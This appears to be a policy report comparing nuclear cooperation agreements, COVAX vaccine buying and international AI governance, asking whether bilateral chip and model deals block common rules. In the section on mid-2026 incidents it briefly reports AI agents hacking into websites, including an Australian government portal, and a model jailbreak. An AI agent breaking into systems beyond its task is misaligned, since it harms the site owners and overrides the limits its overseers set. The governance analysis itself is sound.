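On 22 July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement expected to last 30 years. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) claims the agreement upholds the highest standards of safety and non-proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) disagrees and calls it a dangerous precedent.

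Part of the dispute is about enrichment. The American "gold standard" requires a partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing and to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access to look for hidden nuclear work. The Saudi agreement could allow uranium enrichment up to 20 percent, well above what an ordinary power reactor needs. The two countries would first carry out a two-year study. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, finds it hard to imagine the study favouring enrichment soon, since Saudi Arabia has no power reactor yet.

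She also points out that only two of the 26 existing American agreements, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet the gold standard. The Saudi inspection terms are more unusual. All of America's other nuclear partners have accepted the Additional Protocol except Argentina and Brazil, which have a regional inspection system. Saudi Arabia instead gets a bilateral safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA would carry out extra checks.

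These extra checks would apply only to facilities under the American agreement, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). If Saudi Arabia later built a plant with another supplier, the IAEA would have its ordinary inspection rights there but perhaps not the extra ones. This partly reverses what happened in the 1960s, because the IAEA would carry out the inspections but two governments would decide where the stricter checks apply.

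Saudi Arabia had some leverage because it could buy reactors elsewhere. It has long said it could turn to China or Russia, which have different standards, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. The threat is more believable for reactors than for enrichment, a sensitive technology that neither country has shown much interest in sharing, as Menton notes. In return for looser conditions, the United States gets a privileged position for its nuclear industry. The public text does not explain how exclusive that position is, and two side letters are confidential.

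The Saudi agreement could also affect the conditions in other countries' agreements. The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing in 2009, but its agreement permits revision if the United States gives a neighbour better terms. This works like a most-favoured-nation clause. People who want common rules usually like such clauses, but this one would spread the weaker terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi nuclear deal would set a dangerous new proliferation precedent* also raises the question of whether the next country to buy American technology would want the same treatment.

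If the United States did supply enrichment technology, it could again come into conflict with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. Since 2011 these have required buyers of such technology to have the Additional Protocol or a regional arrangement like the one between Argentina and Brazil. Saudi Arabia has neither, so the United States might have to seek another exception or ignore the guidelines.

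In early December 2026, the Saudi nuclear agreement was still before Congress and would become law in mid-December unless both chambers voted against it, a decision President Trump could veto. The Senate was about to vote, and congressional aides expected a close result, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026). Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Muslim countries established relations with Israel. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) notes that the agreement itself does not mention Israel. A country that wants American nuclear technology may therefore face new political demands even after signing an agreement.

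### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI researchers disagree about how much they can learn from nuclear history. Hatz cites critics who object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy. AI software is also harder to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts do not agree on how dangerous AI is. Hatz accepts many of these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it can reveal which policies would fail for AI. The two technologies do not need to be very similar for that purpose.

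Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows more directly from the nuclear system. He proposes an international agency to certify countries' rules for frontier AI, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would let only certified countries import the most advanced chips. He argues that AI is in one way easier to control than nuclear technology, because many steps in its supply chain depend on only one to three companies, fewer than make the goods on the nuclear suppliers' list.

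This proposal would use access to chips as an incentive, as the United States already does in its bilateral deals, but under common conditions. Belfield assumes that progress in AI will continue to depend on ever more compute, and accepts that his case would be much weaker otherwise. He also expects the process to take a long time, because the nuclear system took decades to build. Hatz reports the criticism that a club of advanced countries could entrench inequality, as critics say the nuclear system has done.

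The history of nuclear inspections seems a more useful guide to governing chips than the history of the bomb. Chips are physical goods that suppliers can count, and supplier and recipient could let an agency take over their checks without agreeing on disarmament. The history of inspections is less helpful for models, since a person who asks a model a question receives no physical item that an inspector could later find.

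### How rich countries bought vaccines first

In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine alliance Gavi and the epidemic research fund CEPI set up COVAX, a scheme to jointly buy Covid-19 vaccines for many countries. Donors would pay for the doses of 92 poorer countries, and richer ones could buy through the scheme with their own money. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, and each country would at first get enough for about 20 percent of its people.

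COVAX let richer countries also buy directly from manufacturers. Before any vaccine had finished its trials, many signed advance purchase contracts that gave them priority for delivery, often paying part of the price upfront. In May 2020 the United States promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion for about 300 million doses. Anthony So and Joshua Woo of Johns Hopkins University counted orders for almost 7.5 billion doses by mid-November 2020. High-income countries, with 14 percent of the world's population, had reserved 51 percent of them.

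COVAX had to raise money from donors before it could place large orders, and had collected only about $2.4 billion by the end of 2020. It reached an agreement with Pfizer in January 2021 for up to 40 million doses. By then the European Union had arranged to buy up to 600 million doses of the same vaccine.

An early order matters even if every buyer pays the same price. Suppose a factory makes 100 million doses a month and has already promised 600 million to others. A new buyer has to wait six months for its first dose. More money could pay for another factory, but building and approving it also takes months.

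The advance contracts also paid for trials and factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so they probably increased the total supply and made doses available sooner. COVAX benefited from this too. But some governments ordered far more than they needed. Canada had contracts for several times its population's needs and still took doses from COVAX in early 2021.

### India's export halt

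COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine cheaply and in large quantities. In March 2021, as infections rose at home, India stopped most vaccine exports. COVAX warned that this could delay up to 90 million doses in March and April. UNICEF later expected COVAX to be 190 million doses short by the end of June. The Serum Institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November.

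India was facing a severe wave of infections when it halted vaccine exports, and few governments would have continued exporting in its position. But the halt shows that a common buying scheme does not protect its members if one supplier state can stop the goods at the border. COVAX's contracts with the manufacturer could not override the Indian government's decision.

COVAX delivered less than half its target for 2021 and reached 1 billion doses only in mid-January 2022. Many were surplus doses donated by rich countries. Donated doses often arrived at short notice and close to their expiry date, and poorer countries turned down more than 100 million of them in December 2021 alone. By the end of that year, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

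Besides being short of doses, some countries lacked the refrigerators, staff or public demand to use the ones they had. These problems mattered less in the first half of 2021, when most poorer countries had very few doses to give. The advance contracts had to last only a few months to defeat the common scheme, since doses were most valuable during the shortage. Chip deals could have a similar effect even though chips soon become outdated.

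### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it has not taken effect. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until an annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). The annex covers the sharing of samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and of vaccines made using them.

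The idea is that countries would quickly share pathogens and their genetic sequences, which companies need to develop vaccines. In exchange, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to 20 percent of their output in a pandemic, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these doses according to need.

The negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes competing models from African countries and the EU. Both include binding contracts, but governments disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms that the WHO would later use in negotiations with each company. More than 80 countries proposed draft contracts in December 2025. With standard contracts, the WHO would not have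 to bargain with manufacturers during an emergency, when it would be in a weak position.

Countries also disagree about anonymous access to genetic sequences, which developed countries favour, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. A company can design some vaccines from a sequence, without a sample of the virus. If it downloads the sequence anonymously, the WHO may be unable to prove that the company owes anyone doses. Developing countries therefore risk giving up their main bargaining tool before they know what they will get in return.

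At the September 2026 round, governments were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November they repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Sixty countries would then have to ratify the agreement before it took effect. The United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, is not expected to ratify it.

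Countries therefore still get vaccines on the same terms as before. If a pandemic began tomorrow, rich countries could again reserve most of the early doses. Even once the agreement takes effect, it would set aside only a share of production, and governments could compete for the rest.

### Fear of misuse and fear of shortage

Nuclear suppliers wanted common rules because each was safer if the others were also strict. A weapon made with French technology could threaten the United States as easily as one made with American technology. Vaccine buyers were in nearly the opposite position during the shortage, since each dose one country received left another waiting. They also shared an interest in ending the pandemic everywhere, but each government had to answer first to voters who wanted to be vaccinated themselves.

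Fear of misuse was not enough to produce common rules. It was already strong in 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether the United States should destroy its bombs before or after a control system was working. The later rules were more modest and let nuclear powers keep their weapons and suppliers keep selling to their customers. Governments also had years to work out these rules, while vaccine buyers had only months.

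The nuclear rules and COVAX also addressed different problems. The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets the conditions a buyer must accept before receiving sensitive goods, but not how much each buyer gets. COVAX tried to divide a scarce supply, which is much harder because a larger share for one country means a smaller or later one for another. Chip deals combine the two problems. Supplier states might agree fairly easily on customer checks and inspections, since each could be harmed by chips that another had sold carelessly. They would have much less reason to agree on how many chips each recipient should get while chips are scarce.

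## Multilateral efforts on AI and what they have produced

Governments have several forums in which they could agree on common checks for chip buyers. None has produced a binding rule on who may buy chips, rent compute or use a frontier model. The bilateral deals have therefore not replaced a working system of common access, though they could make it harder to build one.

| Effort | Members | Legal force | Main output | Chips, compute or model access |
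|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | None | Reports and discussions | Topics include AI capacity and open models |
| AI summits, 2023 onwards | 28 countries and the EU at first, nearly 90 endorsers in 2026 | None | Declarations, a scientific report, company promises | A voluntary charter |
| Council of Europe convention | European and some other states | Binds states that ratify it, once in force | A treaty and a method for assessing risks | None |
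| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members | None | Joint tests of models | No right of access to models |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China's proposal | Undecided in 2025 | None by late 2025 | Could help poorer countries with compute |

### The UN and the summits

The UN General Assembly created its panel and Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity and report each year on the evidence about AI's risks and benefits, but they may not prescribe policy. Governments planned to hold the Dialogue yearly, starting in Geneva in July 2026 and moving to New York in 2027. Each meeting ends with a summary by its chairs. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI.

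American support for multilateral work on AI has faded. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a US resolution on trustworthy AI and a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, both without a vote. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

The international AI summits first focused on safety. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the participants, including the United States and China, declared that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and backed an international scientific report on AI safety. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say what level of risk would make them stop developing a model. Later hosts paid more attention to investment and to spreading the benefits of AI. About 60 countries signed the Paris summit's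 statement in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused.

Both of them endorsed the Delhi summit's declaration a year later. The summit also produced a charter on wider access to basic AI resources, but the charter does not oblige any country to supply anything. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The number of endorsers had roughly tripled since Bletchley, probably in part because the texts required so little of them. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

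### A treaty, a network and a Chinese proposal

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, which had not happened a year later. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. Governments have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and they need not apply the convention to national security. It does not require them to give other countries access to chips.

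The network of AI safety and security institutes, formed in November 2024, links Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China. In its first joint test, on an open-weight model from Meta, its experts found that small differences in method could change the results. Joint testing could help governments agree on what counts as a dangerous model. But each institute has to arrange its own access to models that stay on their developers' servers. Britain's institute lost early access and regained it within weeks in autumn 2026.

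China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies. He said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", as Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported. Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its seat. China's wider plan for AI governance includes help with computing infrastructure in poorer countries. The organisation could therefore deal with compute more directly than the UN does, although China probably has few advanced chips to spare.

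### Why governments have not agreed on more

Most explanations begin with the United States. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that the country has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty because it can regulate them at home. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in a day without an agreement with any other government, which supports their argument. The United States is evidently willing to restrain its companies but prefers to decide alone when to do so. At the APEC summit in November 2026, President Trump said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

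China is more willing than the United States to support global institutions, but it has its own reasons to avoid strict ones. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept outside verification that would reveal a model's confidential weights and training process to third parties. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks both countries have this problem, because each now guards its leading models as strategic assets. He adds that China would not want anyone to inspect its smuggled chips.

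This objection is weaker for an agreement that only counts chips in declared data centres, since an inspector can do that without seeing any model weights. But a government with smuggled chips could leave them out of its declaration. Inspectors would then need the right to search undeclared sites, which is much harder to get.

Many other governments complain that they have no say. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven international initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, propose a system centred on the UN, with fairer representation for developing countries. They also blame export controls and "technological blockades" for making countries less willing to cooperate. They led this work for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, and the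 paper's conclusions are close to the Chinese government's position.

Many states distrust the existing forums partly because they have been excluded. Exclusion does not explain why the United States and China have agreed on so little, since both attended the Bletchley summit and have seats at the UN.

The need for chips may also weaken support for common rules. Wilkinson and colleagues write that many developing countries prioritize access to AI infrastructure over making their own rules. They also think some governments that might have copied the EU's AI Act turned instead to bilateral relationships with the United States or China. Leicht expects middle powers to avoid a process led by China, because they could lose access to American compute and models if they joined.

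These are plausible ways for bilateral deals to displace multilateral ones, but neither work documents a government that changed its position for this reason. The timing also suggests the deals were not the main cause of the deadlock, because the Gulf chip deals began in May 2025, after the summits in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris had ended without binding rules.

### Does agreement need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after an AI crisis has made inaction too damaging. They cite the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks, and the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. A crisis can concentrate authority and weaken those who would normally block a decision, but only briefly, so they want governments to prepare treaty texts and agree on "red lines" beforehand. They would also give AI institutes a formal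 role in emergencies.

Governments can reach multilateral agreements quickly, as they did after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later governments adopted a convention that requires a country to warn others quickly of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The negotiators could build on guidelines for such warnings that the IAEA had published in 1985.

Leicht also expects agreements to follow crises, but he focuses on why institutions designed in advance fail. He thinks the great powers lack incentives and governments disagree too much about how important AI is. When the Biden administration divided the world into tiers for chip exports, he saw little of the hard bargaining he would have expected from governments that understood the stakes.

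Governments may also change their minds during the talks. He cites the AI Act, which began as a technical law about consumer markets. As AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from their advisers and reopened earlier compromises, and the law almost failed. A worldwide treaty would probably take longer and so face more such changes. He therefore expects political leaders to make narrow deals in a hurry, and wants experts to have simple proposals ready for them.

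His best example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country. But the inspectors who checked whether Iran kept to the deal came from the IAEA, which governments had founded in 1957. A later agreement can depend on an institution that achieved little at first. This is a serious objection to giving up on institutions designed in advance, and it fits Wilkinson and colleagues' view that crisis responses work best when governments can use existing bodies. The UN panel and the institute network could become useful in this way.

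The crisis argument is difficult to test, because its supporters can say that any incident that leads to no agreement was too small. Some very large shocks have also produced little. The atomic bombs of 1945 did not persuade governments to accept the Baruch Plan, and the Pandemic Agreement that followed Covid-19 is still not in force. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that a crisis guarantees nothing and treat the response to Covid-19 as a cautionary tale.

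### The incidents of mid-2026

Events in 2026 provided a modest test, starting with the jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. OpenAI later acknowledged that its AI agents, which carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites. One was an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The United States responded to the jailbreak by barring foreigners from access, and its allies mostly asked for access rather than common rules on when a government may cut it off. India likewise kept its vaccines for domestic use in 2021. A crisis can therefore push a supplier state to keep a technology for itself, whereas the Chatham House argument depends on a crisis having the opposite effect.

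In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. This fits Leicht's prediction fairly well, because the agreement was narrow and the two leaders made it themselves. But the incidents can explain only part of it, because the two governments had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. No binding multilateral rule is known to have followed. The incidents caused far less visible harm than Chernobyl did, so they do not show what governments would do after a real disaster.

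### Talks between the United States and China

Unlike the chip deals, the US–China talks are between rivals and mainly about avoiding danger. The two countries agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, which give neither country any chips.

The talks began under the previous American administration. In April 2024 the two foreign ministers agreed to hold a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, VOV World reported, and officials met in Geneva the following month. When Presidents Biden and Xi met that November, they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts.

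The September agreement came during Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and China's State Council describing, in almost the same words, a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel". But the two governments did not agree on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the Chinese text kept the term "AI".

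| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI risks and benefits | White House confirmed it | Government confirmed it |
| A channel for AI incidents | White House confirmed the plan | Government confirmed the plan |
| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects it | No known confirmation |
| Keeping AI under human control | Bessent expects to exchange practices | Xi called for it |
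| No major military action without a human | Bessent announced it | No known confirmation |

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not yet published its own account.

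For now, the largest claim about Shenzhen rests on one official's account of a private conversation. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's remark about human control is consistent with this, but it does not mention weapons. Bessent also referred first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" operations, which would exclude many uses of AI in war. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

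The incident channel is better established but still vague. Bessent said in November that the governments were setting it up so that each could promptly warn the other, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. The Straits Times quotes Stephen Wu, an investor, who asks who would be at each end and whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a cyberattack that used AI or a market crash.

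Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, describes when the channel might help. If American AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need to assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. A message might not be enough, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Washington would probably have to share evidence, such as the agents' logs, which in the United States a private company would usually hold.

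Disputes over chips could also interrupt the talks. The new American restrictions came out in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and China threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She thinks Chinese officials see infighting in Washington and do not know whom to talk to. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

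### Could the channel admit other countries?

Australia has an interest in joining because OpenAI's agents hacked one of its government's portals. The published terms of the US–China channel do not require either country to warn a third one. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wants the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes American support less likely, but a duty to warn others is much milder than regulation and would not stop a company from releasing a model.

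Similar arrangements have spread before, though sometimes slowly. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their navies. The Soviet Union later signed similar agreements with Britain, France and other countries. In 2014 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a nonbinding common code for unplanned encounters.

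The convention adopted after Chernobyl offers a quicker route, because a country can send its warning through the IAEA instead of needing a separate line to every government. An AI version would need a shared definition of a reportable incident and an organisation to pass on the warnings. The institute network has technical experts but does not include China. The UN does, but it has much less technical capacity.

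More members would also increase the risk of leaks, and a leaked warning about an unrepaired security flaw could help an attacker. The United States and China could address this by sharing the details only with each other and sending other countries a shorter warning. Lock-in should be less of a problem than with chips, because neither the United States nor China would lose much if Australia also heard about an accident.

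## Where frontier AI differs from the older sectors

The United States and China could warn other countries about AI accidents without giving up much. Common rules on access to chips and models would require much more of a supplier state. The history of air routes, tariffs, reactors and vaccines is only a partial guide to whether governments will agree on such rules, because AI differs from these older sectors in at least seven ways that affect lock-in. Some make bilateral deals harder to replace with a common agreement, and others make them easier to replace.

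### The number of suppliers

Belfield reports between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, but only one to three companies at many stages of chip production. His paper dates from 2024 and his nuclear figures from 2019, but the chip figures have held up. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) still lists ASML as the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, three producers of the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC as the maker of almost all advanced logic chips. China is far behind, with an output of AI chips in 2025 equal to 1 to 4 percent of American production, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

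A country that dislikes Washington's terms can rarely buy comparable chips elsewhere. In the nuclear sector, by contrast, Brazil could turn to West Germany, which offered it enrichment technology in 1975. The lack of alternative suppliers strengthens lock-in, because the United States can deal with its partners separately without losing their orders to a competitor. However, only a few governments would have to agree on common conditions of supply. Belfield's proposed chip agreement needs only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and he thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry of advanced chips. A common agreement would be fairly easy to run, but the United States could easily block it.

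Frontier models come from more developers, including several in China, so the effect is weaker for model access.

### What each side gives

Governments exchange air routes for air routes, but in a chip deal the recipient offers something different in return, such as capital, electricity, minerals or a change of policy. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy suggest that a host country's most valuable contribution may be speed. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, which is more than doubling its electricity price would cost. They trust the model's general trends more than its individual figures. They also estimate that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, excluding any delays from the war with Iran, compared with 24 in the United States and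 42 in Germany.

What partners offer in return for access varies, which makes it hard to measure on a common scale, and by negotiating separately the supplier can ask each partner for whatever that partner has. Both effects strengthen lock-in.

Hosting data centres may give some recipients leverage of their own. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing capacity could cause real damage if it credibly threatened to take that capacity offline. Such a host could press for better terms, as Britain did in 1977 when American airlines needed to land in London.

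### How soon the goods are out of date

Operators replace AI chips and servers every three to six years. Nvidia announced in 2024 that it would release new chips every year instead of every two years. By contrast, nuclear reactors can run for decades, and the restrictive Bermuda II agreement on air routes lasted three decades.

Models become outdated even faster. According to scores and release dates from the research organisation Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, a new model took the lead about six times between August 2025 and April 2026, or roughly every six weeks. The margins were well within the uncertainty of the scores, so the exact order matters less than the pace. By comparison, the United States took fourteen months to turn its chip framework with the UAE into a regulation.

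Governments cannot stockpile next year's chips or models, so they have to keep returning to the supplier. A deal that covers only current products soon loses most of its value, which weakens lock-in.

### How easily the supplier can take them back

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two models within hours, but it has no comparable way to recall a chip after delivery. Foreign users of a model lack the protections that agreements in older sectors provide. Airlines under the Bermuda agreements had a year's notice before they could lose their routes, and most investment treaties protect existing investors for 10 to 20 years after the treaty ends.

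Easy withdrawal weakens legal lock-in because the supplier can drop an old deal whenever a better common agreement is available. But recipients have seen how quickly the US government can change its policy, so they may not trust its promises in the new agreement. A country that already has its chips can wait for better terms, at least until the chips become outdated.

Engineers might eventually make chips almost as easy to withdraw as models. Belfield describes a small extra processor that would need a regularly renewed electronic certificate. If the certificate lapsed, the chip would slow down or stop. Recipients would probably resist this, since much of the appeal of owning chips is that nobody else can switch them off.

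### Who owns them

Governments can trade landing rights and tariff cuts because they control them. Companies own most of the advanced chips and frontier models, just as companies owned the factories that supplied COVAX. A foreign government that wants a model may therefore have no negotiating partner who can promise it. Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East reports that Germany's central bank publicly called for European access to Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026 but could not compel the company to provide it. In May, a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not expect early access to every frontier model.

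According to Yadav, the White House had also blocked an earlier proposal by Anthropic to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing capacity. The company wanted to share its model more widely than its government did. Companies generally want more customers, so they are likely to lobby against exclusive deals, which weakens lock-in. But they also want to keep existing customers, and long contracts with a single developer strengthen lock-in.

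Companies may resist inspections too. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, for fear of losing trade secrets.

### Whether anything else will do

A country that loses access to an American model can usually switch to an open-weight one, many of which are Chinese. Its loss depends on how far these models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has tested a leading Chinese model. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a much smaller gap, while Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts a larger one.

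| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models and the frontier, overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| The Business Times, October 2026 | Top Chinese and American models on one benchmark | 3 percent in score |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model and the frontier in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
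| Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | Chinese models and the frontier, a projection | Up to 9 months |

Much of the disagreement over how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from the choice of test. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent figure is based on LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Tom's Hardware cites another index, on which the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model 65, a gap of 28 percent. The Tom's Hardware projection assumes that tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against training on American models' answers will slow Chinese companies.

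Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform, perhaps because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It also notes that some private testers run open models through outside companies, so their results may understate the models' performance. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of four months would roughly match CAISI's eight, but the two used different tests, so this may be a coincidence.

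A lag of four to eight months is probably tolerable for most office work. Yadav argues that open models only have to be good enough, and that Chinese ones already are for most business uses. Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers a choice of many models, rose from under 2 percent in October 2024 to more than 45 percent in April 2026, though OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most governments or large companies. Scientists may need more capable models. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) finds open models noticeably less useful for theoretical physics and warns that researchers who had to rely on them would be at a disadvantage.

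Good substitutes weaken lock-in because they let a country refuse a poor deal. They help less in cybersecurity, where a defender whose model is six months behind may face attackers with newer ones. They also don't reduce the need for chips, since open models still have to run on them, and the best chips have hardly any substitutes.

### Who else could be harmed

A careless bilateral deal on AI could endanger a third country, as could one on nuclear technology. A deal on air routes rarely does, though it may make flights more expensive. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with such a model can target people anywhere, regardless of who supplied the chips it runs on.

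As with nuclear exports, this shared danger weakens lock-in for safety rules, but much less for rules on access. Even common checks on customers would have little effect on open-weight models.

### Short-lived chips in long-lived buildings

The best reason to expect weak lock-in is that most of the money spent on building a data centre goes into equipment that soon needs replacing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that servers, chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of a data centre's capital costs. Their financial model covers twelve years and assumes new chips every four, so the operator buys chips three times. At each purchase, the operator may need a new licence, and its government can ask for different terms. If a good common agreement were available when the chips needed replacing, the country could join without abandoning much of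 its investment.

But the operator will probably put the new chips into the same building. The site may have taken years to connect to the grid, and power contracts often run for a decade or more. India has promised foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, long enough for five sets of chips at this rate. For a 100-megawatt data centre, the tax savings could exceed half a billion dollars.

Software can also tie buyers to one supplier. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek, one of China's strongest AI companies, is moving its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to a Huawei alternative. A government ministry that had built its systems around one supplier would have far fewer engineers to make a similar move.

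Chips need replacing long before the buildings that house them, which tends to help the supplier, because a country that has built a data centre badly needs the next generation of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt facility earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so an operator without chips could hardly afford to hold out for a better deal. The supplier can therefore tighten its terms at each renewal. Frequent bargaining creates more opportunities for a common agreement, but it does not give the supplier a reason to offer one.

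The recipient still has some leverage. An American company that owns the building would lose money too, and would probably lobby Washington for the licence. The host government can also tax the site or change the rules for it, and the company cannot move the site abroad.

### Applying the three conditions

Bilateral deals prevent a common agreement only if a state whose consent is necessary prefers them to a common agreement, the other states cannot offer it enough to win its consent, and the deals keep their value until a common agreement is on offer.

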